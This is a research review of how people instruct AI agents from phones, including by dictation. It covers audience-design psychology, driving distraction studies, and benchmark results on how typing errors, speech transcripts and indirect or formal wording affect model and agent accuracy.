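The widest gap is in email. According to *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), the median reply was 20 words on phones, 27 on tablets and 60 on computers. Much of this difference probably comes from which emails people choose to answer on a phone. In interviews for *A Need-finding Study for Understanding Text Entry in Smartphone App Usage* (2021), about half the participants said they seldom wrote email on their phones, and others answered only when they could do so quickly and avoided formal or important messages. People may likewise wait until they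 are at a computer to give an agent complicated instructions. If so, phone instructions would be shorter without leaving out anything necessary.

Web searches are an exception to the pattern. *Mobile Information Retrieval* (2019), a review of research on searching by phone, describes logs from 2006 in which phone queries had slightly more words than desktop ones. *Understanding Mobile Search Task Relevance and User Behaviour in Context* (2018) reports that mobile queries were also longer in a later log that included iPhones. Searches are very short on any device, with an average of 2.3 words in the phone logs used in *Putting Language into Context Using Smartphone-Based Keyboard Logging* (2024), so there is little to cut. The same may be true of the six words about Sam. The user might well have typed the same six at her desk, in which case the phone keyboard adds a risk of typos but not of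 missing details.

Messages to AI systems are short too. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of real conversations with AI assistants, the median user message was 13 tokens, or roughly ten words. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares real customers of a customer-service agent with the simulated customers that developers use for testing. The real customers' text had a median length of 19 words, compared with 111 for the simulated customers. Tests with simulated users may therefore give agents much fuller instructions than real users do. Neither paper reports results for phones and computers separately.

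*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found that people use it for different things on different devices, with health the main topic on phones. But Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) explain in a company post of the same title that their system extracts only a summary of each conversation. A summary can give the topic, but not how many words the user typed or which details they left out.

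Phone messages can be more specific than desktop ones. In January 2026, phone users who asked Copilot about health were far more likely to mention particular symptoms of their own or a relative's, while desktop users more often asked broad research questions, according to Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026). This is better evidence of what people use phones for than of how the keyboard affects what they write, and any comparison of instructions would have to separate the two effects.

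No published study seems to have compared the instructions that the same person gives an agent on a phone and on a computer. Two teams have compared other kinds of text that the same people wrote on both devices. Melumad and colleagues found 1,103 people who had posted reviews from both, but compared only their emotional language. Pelleg and colleagues found 479 people who had written posts on both, but compared only which letters they used. A direct test would give people the same goals and calendar, assign the device at random, and count how many necessary details reached the agent. It should also include dictation, which is usually faster than typing on a phone, to find out whether people still leave things out when entering words takes less effort.

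## Does divided attention make people harder to understand?

People in a hurry take less account of what their listener knows, and people who are driving tell stories less accurately. They also tend to believe that others have understood them when they haven't. A user who instructs an agent while doing something else is therefore probably harder to understand. But in most of these experiments, one person described objects or retold stories to another person, and none of the experiments gives a rate of misreadings that could be used in the formula for deciding when to ask.

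### Planning from one's own viewpoint

Suppose a user has a weekly call with Sam and says "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow." She is thinking of one call, so the instruction seems clear to her. To notice that an agent might cancel the whole series, she would have to set aside what she knows and read the sentence as the agent will. Psychologists call fitting words to a listener "audience design," and they disagree about how much effort it takes.

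On one account, people plan what to say from their own viewpoint, then check the plan against what the listener knows and revise it if they have time. The check is thought to take effort and to compete with other demands on the mind. *Optimal Design in Language Production* (Haywood, 2004), a doctoral thesis, reviews this research. Skipping the check usually does no harm, because two people in the same room can see much the same things. Words that make sense to the speaker mostly make sense to the listener, who can ask if they don't.

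The psychologists Brown and Dell proposed this account in 1987, after experiments in which people read 20 short stories and retold them. In one story a robber stabs a man, either with a knife or with an ice pick. Speakers named the ice pick more often than the knife. That helps a listener, who would otherwise assume a knife, but speakers might also have named the ice pick because it struck them as odd. So Brown and Dell gave some listeners a picture that showed the weapon, and let the speakers know whether the listener could see it. The picture made no difference to how often speakers named the ice pick in the same clause as the stabbing. But when the listener had no picture, speakers more often added the weapon in a later clause, as if they had noticed only after they began that the listener needed to be told.

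If people instruct agents in the same way, they will mention what seems unusual to them and leave out what seems obvious. For example, someone who has never considered ending the series would leave out "this week only" because it seems obvious.

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When Do Speakers Take Into Account Common Ground?*, tested whether speakers skip the later check under pressure. As Haywood describes it, a speaker and a listener sat at a computer with a barrier between them, so each saw only half of the screen. A shape such as a circle moved from the speaker's half to the listener's and sometimes changed on the way. The speaker had to describe it well enough for the listener to judge whether it had changed. A second shape, such as a smaller circle, stayed still. The researchers told half of the speakers that the listener could see the second shape, and the other half that the listener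 never saw it. They also made half of the speakers start talking within 1.5 seconds.

In an experiment by Horton and Keysar, speakers described a moving circle to a listener who sometimes couldn't see a second, smaller circle. Calling the moving one "the large circle" makes sense only if the listener can see both. Speakers who could take their time used adjectives like "large" less often when the listener couldn't see the second circle, but speakers who had to start within 1.5 seconds used them equally often whether or not the listener could see it. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan what to say without considering the listener, and remove the useless word only when they have time.

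The mistake in this experiment was an unnecessary word, which seldom does much harm. Leaving out a necessary word would be more serious for an agent, and the experiment is only indirect evidence that hurried people do this too. It also tested haste, which is different from divided attention. A user who is crossing a road may have plenty of time to finish her sentence but little attention to spare for it.

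Later work looked more directly at attention. Lane and Ferreira (2008) found that speakers referred more often to an object hidden from the listener when the researchers made that object stand out, although the listener had no use for the information. Trying harder may not help. The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Audience design* describes a 2012 study in which Wardlow Lane and Liersch offered speakers points or cash to keep the hidden object secret. The reward made them more likely to give it away with a word such as "big". Similarly, a user still annoyed by the length of last week's call might refer to tomorrow's half-hour call as "that long thing with Sam", and the agent would look for a long meeting.

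### Do speakers allow for the listener from the start?

Other psychologists think that speakers use common ground from the start. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, treat it as essential to how people refer to things. When a wife tells her husband "The door is open", she relies on their common ground to make clear which door she means. Galati and Brennan (2010) describe the disagreement as being about whether speakers begin from their own perspective and then adjust for social context, or whether social context is one of the constraints that shape what they plan to say.

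People adjust their descriptions to what their listener knows. Haywood describes an experiment by Isaacs and Clark in which pairs of people sorted 16 postcards of New York landmarks without being told whether their partner knew the city. New Yorkers soon worked it out, and used a bare name such as "the Citicorp Building" with one another but added a description for outsiders. In another experiment, speakers described abstract figures to the same partner six times, and their descriptions got shorter. They kept the descriptions short for a new partner who had watched and listened throughout, but gave fuller ones to a new partner who had waited in another room.

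These speakers had time to think, so their behaviour fits both accounts. Stronger evidence for the rival account comes from Lockridge and Brennan, who repeated the ice-pick experiment in 2002 with different listeners. Brown and Dell's listener was an assistant who had heard the same stories many times, while the new listeners had never heard them and would have to remember them. With these listeners, speakers were somewhat more likely to name an unusual weapon early when the listener had no picture.

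Haywood also found in her own experiments that the listener's behaviour can affect how much attention speakers pay to the listener's viewpoint. This is discouraging for dictation to an agent, because the user gets no nods or puzzled looks while she speaks.

Polichak and Gerrig (1998), in *Common Ground and Everyday Language Use*, replied to Horton and Keysar. According to Haywood, they objected that time pressure could just as well disrupt the speaker's initial attempt to work out what the listener knows. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that people plan from their own viewpoint and correct themselves later. The objection is a good one, but it matters more for theories of speech than for AI agents, because the hurried speaker makes less allowance for the listener under either explanation.

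A third possibility is that people rarely work out what their listener knows. On the memory-based view that the University of Edinburgh page describes, a speaker who strongly associates a person with a piece of information treats it as shared. That would take little attention, so people should still be able to do it while walking to the station. But it could cause misunderstandings with an AI agent. Suppose the user talks to an agent all week about her calls with Sam Ortiz, then opens a new session that has no record of those conversations. The agent has the same name and voice, so she may well say "the thing with Sam" to it without thinking.

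Researchers haven't settled this question. *The impact of shared knowledge on speakers' prosody* cites work in which speakers chose clearer expressions only when a listener was present, and another study in which drawing attention to the listener's viewpoint changed nothing. The design of the experiments may be part of the problem. Do et al. (2022) note that most studies of audience design have people name or describe objects by features such as size and colour. An instruction also contains an action, and often a time or a limit, and people may treat those differently.

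Knowledge is also divided more neatly in laboratory studies than between a user and an agent, who each know things the other doesn't. Barr et al. (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, observe that research on how listeners take a speaker's viewpoint has relied largely on cases where the listener can see everything the speaker sees and something more. If the user thought for a moment, she might add "this week only", but even with her full attention she probably wouldn't rule out the lunch with Sam Lee, because she has forgotten it.

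### Feeling understood

A user who knew her message was unclear could fix it, or tell the agent to check with her before acting. But people are not good at recognizing when their messages are unclear, even when they are concentrating.

In *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) had speakers say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning of each. The study had 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, according to Schonwald's university news report, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*. Twelve of the sentences had an ambiguous structure, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter". The researchers warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous.

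Listeners still got the meaning wrong 39% of the time, and in 46% of those cases the speaker believed they had understood. When listeners were right, the speaker doubted it only 12% of the time. (Schonwald says that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong 46% of the time, but the other two figures make that impossible.) These figures imply that speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%, and that they were wrong about a quarter of the times they thought so.

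These sentences were harder than most instructions, because the researchers chose them to have two meanings and gave no context that would favour one. The error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would go wrong. The gap between 72% and 61% is more relevant, because it arose even though the speakers knew exactly how they might be misunderstood. They apparently relied on intonation to convey the meaning, and they overestimated their clarity more on ambiguous structures, where intonation might help, than on ambiguous words, where it can't. Someone dictating to an agent that works from a transcript could make the same mistake with less justification, since the transcript leaves out intonation.

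Keysar (1998), in *Language users as problem solvers*, argues that people overestimate how clear they are because once they have one meaning in mind, the words seem to carry it. In one of his experiments, people read about Mark, who went to a restaurant on the advice of his colleague June and told her afterwards that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Some read that the meal had been bad, and others that it had been good. June didn't know which it was, yet readers who knew the meal had been bad thought she was more likely to hear sarcasm in the remark than the other readers did. The result was the same when Mark left her a written note, so the readers weren't just imagining a sarcastic tone of voice.

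That explanation doesn't fit easily with a later finding by Keysar and Henly. They played recordings of the speakers to observers who knew the intended meanings, and the observers did not systematically overestimate how well the listeners had understood. If knowing the meaning were enough to make the words seem clear, the observers should have made the same mistake as the speakers. Keysar later suggested that the effort of speaking makes it harder for speakers to notice that they are difficult to understand.

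Some evidence suggests that pressure makes this worse. Keysar had argued that correcting for another person's viewpoint is slow and demanding, so people under pressure would correct too little. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that people judging what someone else would perceive relied more on their own viewpoint under time pressure, and less when rewarded for accuracy.

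Written messages have the same problem. *Egocentrism over E-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments on whether people can tell how their emails will come across. In one, senders expected recipients to distinguish sarcastic statements from serious ones about 78% of the time. Recipients did so 73% of the time when they heard the statements spoken, but only 56% when they read them, which is little better than guessing. The senders could "hear" their intended tone and didn't realise it was missing from the text.

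This study was about tone, and few instructions to agents depend on sarcasm, so the 22-point gap shouldn't be applied to requests to cancel meetings. But tone does matter for some indirect requests, such as "I can't make the thing with Sam tomorrow", and the sender may think her meaning is obvious.

Familiarity can add to the overconfidence, which Savitsky and colleagues (2011) call the closeness-communication bias. They quote a woman who expects her husband to help her cook without being told which spice is which, and admits she wants him to know what she knows. They argue that a friend may know what "the thing" is more often than a stranger would, but less often than the speaker expects. Listeners can be overconfident too. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a Chinese dialect. Agents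 that remember past requests may well understand "the thing with Sam" better than new ones do, but the benefit will be smaller if users shorten their messages faster than the agents learn to interpret them.

### Walking and driving

Most research on phones and walking is about whether people walk safely. In *Cell Phones Change the Way We Walk*, Lamberg and Muratori (2012) had 33 people walk towards a target they had seen but could no longer see. Compared with their own earlier attempts, those who texted walked 33% more slowly and those who talked on the phone walked 16% more slowly. The texters also veered off course 61% more. The study shows that texting and walking compete for some shared resource, but it didn't measure how walking affected the messages.

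Walking also shakes the phone. *WalkType* (Goel, Findlater and Wobbrock, 2012) describes a keyboard that uses the phone's motion sensor to compensate for the user's steps. People typing while walking left 45.2% fewer uncorrected errors with it than with an ordinary keyboard, and typed 12.9% faster. Some of that gain came from a better model of where fingers land, which would also help people standing still, so the figures don't isolate the harm done by walking. But they suggest that software can remove many of the typing errors.

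In *Driving Impairs Talking*, Becic, Dell and colleagues (2010) tested how driving affects talking, rather than how talking affects driving. In a simulator, 96 pairs of people, half of them pairs of older adults, retold stories once while one partner was driving and twice while neither was. Drivers retold the stories less accurately and remembered less of what their partners had told them. Their retelling was even less accurate when the driving was harder. They seemed to prioritize driving over speaking.

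Unlike most research on distraction, this study measured the content of what people said. But a driver telling a story has to remember it and keep its events in order, which demands much more of memory than giving a short instruction. The results are therefore a better guide to what might happen when a driver dictates several linked tasks, with names and exceptions, than when a driver says "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow".

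Talking to a modern AI system seems to take about as much attention as talking to a person. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*, Monk, Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, on public roads in Maryland. They recruited 32 drivers, aiming for a final sample of 24 balanced by age and sex. A device on the collarbone buzzed every three to five seconds, and drivers responded by pressing a switch on one finger. Missed buzzes indicate how much attention a task takes. The hardest task, meant as an upper benchmark, combined doing sums with remembering lists of words.

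| Task while driving | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the car's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% | 0.58 seconds |
| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 seconds |
| A single request to Gemini Live | 44.5% | 0.70 seconds |
| A longer conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% | 0.63 seconds |
| Sums and word lists | 52.3% | 0.48 seconds |

Drivers followed the directions throughout, so the first row is close to plain driving. Speaking to Gemini Live raised the share of missed buzzes by 14 to 16 percentage points, about as much as a phone call did. Longer conversations didn't become more demanding as they went on, at least up to 14 turns or six minutes. Monk and colleagues conclude that the load stays below that of the hardest task. But for single requests, which most resemble instructions to an agent, the difference from the hardest task was not statistically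 significant.

The researchers acknowledge that the buzzing test is poor at separating tasks of moderate difficulty, so it could fail to detect that Gemini Live is somewhat harder or easier than a call. Two of the five authors work at Google. The drivers used voice assistants at least three times a week, and people new to voice assistants might find them more tiring.

Monk and colleagues, who were interested in safety, review studies of everyday driving that found no increase in crashes or near-crashes during hands-free calls. Drivers may compensate by slowing down, keeping a greater distance, or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. But those pauses could make a spoken instruction worse. A friend on the phone will wait when a driver stops mid-sentence to join a roundabout, but a voice agent might treat the silence as the end of the request.

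The Maryland study can't show whether that happened, because the researchers did not compare what the drivers said with what they meant. Drivers chose their own topics or took one from a list of suggestions, and the researchers coded the recordings for the number of turns and for habits such as treating Gemini Live as a person.

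## How much typing noise, dictation and casual wording do models absorb?

Language models recover well from typing errors and casual wording. They do worse with rambling speech, with requests that dictation software has condensed, and with requests that people only hint at. Most of the experiments behind these findings try to change only the form of a request and keep its content, so they show how much can go wrong even when a user leaves nothing out.

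### Typing errors

For *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) built HIVE, the Human Input-Variation Engine, which alters a written question in 17 ways. Six are typing errors, and the other eleven are changes that speech and transcription can introduce. The researchers gave the original and altered questions to five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). The questions came from three benchmarks of arithmetic word problems, one of programming tasks and two of multiple-choice questions.

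Typing errors lowered accuracy by a relative 3.0% on average, so a model that got 59% of the original questions right would get about 57% of the altered ones right. The relative loss was 5.0% for hitting a neighbouring key, 2.8% for swapping two letters, and only 0.9% for missing a space.

When the researchers added more errors, accuracy held until about 12% of the words contained one, then fell steeply. With an error in every word, accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems was 30 to 40 points lower. Errors also did more harm when several were in the same word, because a model can usually work out one wrong letter from context but not three.

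Ordinary phone typing probably stays below that level. The volunteers in Palin and colleagues' typing test left 2.3% of characters wrong, which would put errors in at most about one word in nine. But the questions in HIVE average about 40 words, and dozens of correct words help a model identify a wrong one. In a six-word message, one error affects 17% of the words, and which word it affects matters much more. The error in "Cancel the thnig with Sam tomorrow", for example, doesn't make the message any less clear.

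The 12% figure also comes from English. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated slips on the keyboards of 12 languages and tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. With errors in 10% of the words, English scores ranged from a 2.0% gain to a 5.6% loss, depending on the model family. One family lost 17.5% in Bengali, and another lost 15.8% in Russian. Scores fell most on tasks that required reasoning. Larger models generally lost less. In the Gemma family, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, but the largest Qwen model did no better than the smallest. Current agents use much larger models, which probably cope better, at least in English.

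Input software can make a small typing slip much worse. People usually type Japanese in Roman letters, which a program converts into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) gives the example of someone who means to type "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" and gets a meaningless string. Mibayashi and Ohshima tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 60.9% on the original questions, and it fell by 6.7 points with wrong keys and by 4.7 points with swapped keys. These figures may understate the harm to an agent, because the answer choices had no errors and could help a model guess the question.

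When the program chose a wrong word that sounded the same, scores fell by only 0.4 points. In one question, it turned "currently" into "original sin", both pronounced "genzai" in Japanese, and models could still answer. Hu and colleagues found that similar swaps in English, such as "weak" for "week", lowered scores by 0.4%, although they made at most three swaps in a question.

The rest of a quiz question usually makes the intended word obvious, but little in "cancel the thing with Dan tomorrow" suggests that the user meant Sam. This difference may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the earlier point that a real but wrong word is more dangerous to an agent than a plain misspelling.

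The tests also leave out some of the most dangerous errors, which are wrong numbers. Hu and colleagues did not add typing errors to numbers, and neither did Zhao and colleagues, because changing a number would often change the correct answer. That makes sense in a test of whether models can recover the intended question. But a user who types "move Sam to 4" when she means 5 has given a clear instruction to do the wrong thing, and being good at reading misspellings won't help the agent catch the mistake.

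Other kinds of noise may matter more in practice than typing errors. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) sorts the problems with users' instructions in a large set of real conversations with agents. The categories include ambiguous instructions, contradictions, irrelevant information and changes of topic, but not typing errors, which may have been rare or seldom caused trouble.

### Dictation, and software that rewrites it

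Simulated speech reduced the models' accuracy in HIVE by an average of 9.7%, about three times as much as typing errors did. A language model rewrote each question as a person might say it, and the researchers then altered many of these transcripts in ways that dictation software might. The loss therefore reflects how people phrase things aloud and how software cleans up their words, but not words that a speech recogniser mishears.

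| Version of the question | Loss of accuracy | Loss where the question was judged unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech, in full sentences | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Casual speech, with "um", "like" and false starts | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Casual speech with the fillers removed | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Casual speech tidied but kept in order, by two different models | 7.0% and 8.1% | 5.5% and 6.4% |
| Casual speech compressed into a short written question | 24.1% | 14.9% |

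Without the last row, the 9.7% average falls to 6.8%, which is still more than twice the loss from typing errors. The difference between speech and typing appeared only when the model had to work out an answer or write a program, not on multiple-choice questions.

Removing the fillers didn't help, although adding them to an otherwise clean written question lowered performance by 4.4%. Casual speech also tends to run on, with clauses joined by "and" or "so", and deleting every "um" leaves that structure in place.

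To see what went wrong, the researchers examined 20 arithmetic problems that one model solved in writing but not in casual speech. They found no mistakes in the arithmetic. In 11 cases, the model had dropped a fact or applied it to the wrong thing, and in five it had lost track of the final question. In one problem, the model had to work out how many plays two DVDs had left after being played 356 and 135 times, given that a DVD lasts for 1,000 plays. When the 1,000-play limit was in a separate sentence, the model applied it to each disc and correctly answered 1,509. When the limit was in the middle of a long spoken sentence, the model applied it to both discs together and answered 509.

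An agent could misjudge the scope of an instruction in the same way. In "cancel the call with Sam and, um, the lunch on Friday and just this week", "just this week" could apply to the lunch, the call or both. Hu and colleagues advise people who dictate to give the facts in order, in separate sentences, and to finish with an explicit question. That seems sensible for a request with several parts, though the evidence comes mostly from arithmetic.

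Compressing the questions did the most damage, partly because it often changed their meaning. The rewriting model was told to make each question as short and direct as possible while preserving its exact meaning. It cut the average length from 41 words in the written original to 26, but a judging model found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept the original meaning. By comparison, 89% of the casual speech versions did so before any cleanup, as did 83% to 85% of the tidied versions.

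Even where the judge found no change in meaning, compression lowered performance by 14.9%. The rewriting model could also move the question to the front, but that explains only part of the loss, since moving it in the written original lowered performance by just 3.0%. Merging several facts into one clause probably did more harm, because it can hide how they relate. Some of the loss may come from changes that the judge missed. The judge was the same 7-billion-parameter model that did most of the rewriting, and when the researchers checked the 20 failed arithmetic problems by hand, they found that it had passed three whose meaning had changed.

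These results are relevant to dictation tools such as Typeless, which use a language model to clean up speech. Hu and colleagues urge their makers to remove hesitations sparingly and not to restructure what the user said. A better rewriting model would presumably make fewer mistakes than the small ones they tested, so the losses in the table are a poor guide to the best commercial tools. But the advice is still good for instructions to agents, because if the tool drops a condition such as "this week only", a user who doesn't reread the text won't notice, and neither will the agent. As with autocorrect, the tool could send the agent both the original transcript and the cleaned-up text.

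### Token survival and extra reasoning

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the loss of the original question's tokens. Across 18 kinds of change, accuracy fell less when a larger share of those tokens survived, with a correlation of 0.79. The number of new tokens mattered much less. Compression kept only 52% of the original tokens, while swapping words for others that sound alike kept 99%.

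This helps explain why a model can ignore a lot of clutter but struggles when a rewrite replaces the user's words. But adding fillers lowered accuracy by 2.6 points even though it kept 95% of the tokens. More importantly, the share of tokens kept, like word error rate, doesn't measure how much each word matters.

In a test of one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic problems, giving the model time to reason before it answered recovered most of the loss from typing errors, but not the loss from speech.

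| Change to the question | Points lost without reasoning | Points lost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong letters | 7.3 | No measurable loss |
| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Added fillers | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Prepared speech | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed speech | 27.0 | 33.5 |

With so few problems, one percentage point is fewer than two questions, so the exact figures mean little. The general pattern is plausible, because a misspelt word still contains clues to the right one. But if compression has removed a fact or changed how two facts relate, the model may reason correctly about the wrong problem.

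When a model was given light extra training on spoken questions, any setting strong enough to close the gap between spoken and written questions also made it worse at the written ones. Memorised benchmark answers can't explain most of the loss from speech, since about 79% of it remained on a newly written set of similar problems.

All the models in HIVE were small, and none used tools. Hu and colleagues caution against treating the losses as estimates for the much stronger models behind real voice assistants. The losses could also be larger or smaller for agents. A benchmark question contains everything needed to answer it, which an instruction to an agent may not, but an agent can search a calendar and find that there is no meeting with "Sma".

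### Casual, formal and indirect requests

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act on what they read. A language model rewrote each request in ten styles. The researchers kept a rewrite only if it preserved every number and other protected detail and a second model judged it equivalent to the original request. Their main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which is more capable than the models in HIVE but no longer among the newest.

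They used three benchmarks. EnronQA asks questions about emails in a person's archive. ToolTalk has 50 conversations in which the agent must make every required tool call and take no wrong action. The version of WorkBench they used has 90 email tasks, and the agent succeeds only if the mailbox and other data end up exactly as they should. The table shows the change in each score in percentage points, with statistically significant changes in bold.

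| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the original wording | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | **−3.2** | **−22.4** | **−10.7** |
| Formal | −1.0 | **−13.9** | **−12.2** |
| Stressed or urgent | +0.5 | −8.7 | **−8.5** |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | **−9.3** | −4.1 |
| Long and rambling | **−3.0** | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Concise | 0.0 | **−9.0** | +4.1 |

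The casual requests were written like many phone messages, with no capital letters, loose punctuation and abbreviations such as "u" and "lmk". They did not significantly change scores on any of the three benchmarks. ToolTalk is too small to rule out a loss of up to 13 points, but the WorkBench result is more precise and close to zero. On WorkBench, the agent's tool calls matched the expected ones much less closely with casual requests, but it completed about as many tasks, so it apparently reached the same results through different calls.

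Indirect wording did the most harm overall. These requests hinted at what the user wanted, or mentioned a need or an uncertainty, much as "I can't make the thing with Sam tomorrow" does. Two other models also scored 19.7 and 14.3 points lower on indirect requests in ToolTalk, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

However, some of the loss on WorkBench may come from missing details. Only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks, mostly because rewrites that hid the action often also lost the name of the record to change. The results still cover all 90 tasks, and it is unclear what the agent received for the other 26. People may well drop details too when they hint, but that would be a separate problem from indirect wording.

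The harm from formal wording is more surprising. Chen and colleagues point out that formal requests often move the main verb into a subordinate clause, as in "I wanted to check whether you could cancel the call." Their rewriting method may also have contributed. They told the rewriting model that every request was a question about an email and suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm". An agent could mistake a command with that opening for a request for information. This result is not enough to conclude that users should avoid being polite to their agents.

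The effect of stress is more relevant to someone in a hurry. Requests that sounded frustrated, anxious or urgent lowered the WorkBench score by 8.5 points, although they contained the same information. The drop on ToolTalk was similar but could be due to chance, and there was none on EnronQA. The ungrammatical requests had unusual word order as well as misspellings, so their results are weak evidence about typing errors alone. Requests in some varieties of English also scored lower. The ToolTalk score fell by 14.7 points when a program added features of Indian English, but this is a worst case because the program added as many of those features as it could.

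### Mostly missing actions, not wrong ones

Indirect and formal wording caused failures mostly by making agents leave out required actions. On ToolTalk, the share of required tool calls that the agent made fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and 10.3 points with formal wording. The rate of wrong actions didn't change significantly in either case.

On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool calls from 0.4% to 12.2%, enough to explain nearly all of the loss. Unwanted changes to the data fell from 8.9% to 4.8%, presumably because an agent that makes no tool calls can't change any data. With indirect wording, the agent nearly always made a tool call, but its calls matched the expected ones less well.

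Some of the agents that made no tool call may have replied with a question, which would count as a failure here but could be right for a real user. Others may have given a fluent answer and left the work undone. For example, if a user says "I can't make the thing with Sam tomorrow" and the agent only offers sympathy, Sam will still expect the user to come.

Omissions also make it hard to limit the damage from misreadings. Drafts, delays and undo buttons restrain an agent that does too much, but they don't help when it fails to act. In that case, the user needs to find out in time what the agent has and hasn't done.

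### Is a short message a problem if nothing is missing?

Brevity alone probably does little harm to a simple request. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested a concise wording that put the request first in one short sentence and was meant to keep every detail. It made no difference on EnronQA. On WorkBench it raised the score by 4.1 points, which could be chance, but a large loss is very unlikely.

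The 9.0-point loss on ToolTalk is harder to dismiss, though it amounts to only about four more failures in 48 conversations. The conversations average nearly four user messages each, and one missed call fails the whole conversation. The share of required calls that the agent made fell by 2.8 points, which wasn't significant, and wrong actions didn't increase. Many of the original messages were already terse, so there was little to cut except content. About 6% of the shortened messages failed the check for unchanged intent, compared with none on WorkBench, and others may have lost content without failing the check.

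The large loss from compression in HIVE occurred when a small model squeezed several related facts into as few words as possible. That is a reason for care with a request such as "move Sam to Thursday unless Dana's in, then Friday, but keep next week's", but it is much less relevant to a short request with one action and one target.

Someone who dictates freely to avoid leaving anything out could get worse results if her agent relies on basic search. In Chen and colleagues' tests with an older keyword search, rambling requests lowered accuracy on EnronQA by 26 points, because the extra words made the right email harder to find. A better search method reduced the loss to 3 points.

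*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of software for smart watches and glasses, also found no penalty for short messages, but it is weak evidence. A tiny model on the device wrote the first eight words of each reply, and a large model elsewhere wrote the rest. The study divided 403 prompts into four groups by length, and the average scores, from shortest to longest, were 4.58, 4.52, 4.69 and 4.64 out of 5. The prompts came from existing question sets and chatbot users, not from people wearing the devices. A model scored the replies for fluency, coherence, repetition and style, but not for correctness. Each group also contained different questions, so the study can't show how shortening a particular request would affect the reply.

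Removing information has a much clearer effect than shortening the wording. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as agents and changed the content they received. In detailed results for five of the models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in ordinary software, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other change.

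## When speech recognition errors become wrong actions

Dictating a message on a phone is about three times as fast as typing it, so a user who dictates has less reason to be brief. The agent, however, receives software's guess at what the user said. Many wrong guesses are harmless, but a wrong name, a wrong number or a missing "not" can change what the agent does.

### What dictation saves, and what it costs

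In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2017), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 students copy short phrases on an iPhone, half of them in English and half in Mandarin. Each student dictated some phrases and typed others.

| | English, speech | English, keyboard | Mandarin, speech | Mandarin, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words a minute | 153 | 52 | 123 | 43 |
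| Errors fixed along the way | 3.93% | 4.72% | 6.67% | 17.73% |
| Errors left at the end | 0.55% | 0.35% | 2.06% | 1.22% |

At the English speeds, dictation saves about five seconds on "cancel the thing with Sam tomorrow" and more than a minute on a hundred-word message, so it helps most with the long, complete instructions that Anthropic recommends.

The error rates in the last row are low because the students saw the transcript and corrected it, mostly with the keyboard. A user who speaks and then pockets the phone skips that step, so the error rate in her English text could be closer to 4.5% than to 0.55%.

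These are best-case figures from nine years ago. The students sat in a quiet room and read phrases from the screen, so they didn't need to pause to think or say "um", which can cause recognition errors. The software came from Baidu, where two of the five researchers worked at the time. In two tests from 2026 described below, recognisers still got between 3% and 8% of words wrong in computer-generated speech.

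### From sound to tool call

Many voice agents are cascades, in which a recogniser turns the sound into text, a language model reads the text and issues tool calls, and a third program speaks the reply. Others use a single "audio-native" model that takes in the sound directly.

Before acting, the agent has to decide whether the user has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a silence, but a user who says "cancel the thing with Sam" may pause to cross a road before adding "just this week". Newer software also checks whether the words so far make a complete request, but that wouldn't help here because "cancel the thing with Sam" is complete on its own.

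*Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the end of speech from the "commitment boundary", the point at which an agent lets a plan, a stored fact or a command depend on its current interpretation. Some agents start work on a request while the user is still talking. If she says, "Cancel Sam, no, sorry, move him to Thursday", such an agent might cancel her call with Sam before she reaches "no". It could safely look up the call that early, as long as it waited before changing anything.

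The recogniser also has to choose between words that sound alike, and it usually passes on only its best guess. Xu and colleagues mention older dialogue systems that also passed on the alternatives, so an agent might receive "Pam, or possibly Sam". An audio-native model receives the sound itself, including the rising tone of an uncertain "Sam?", but there is no transcript to check unless the model also produces one.

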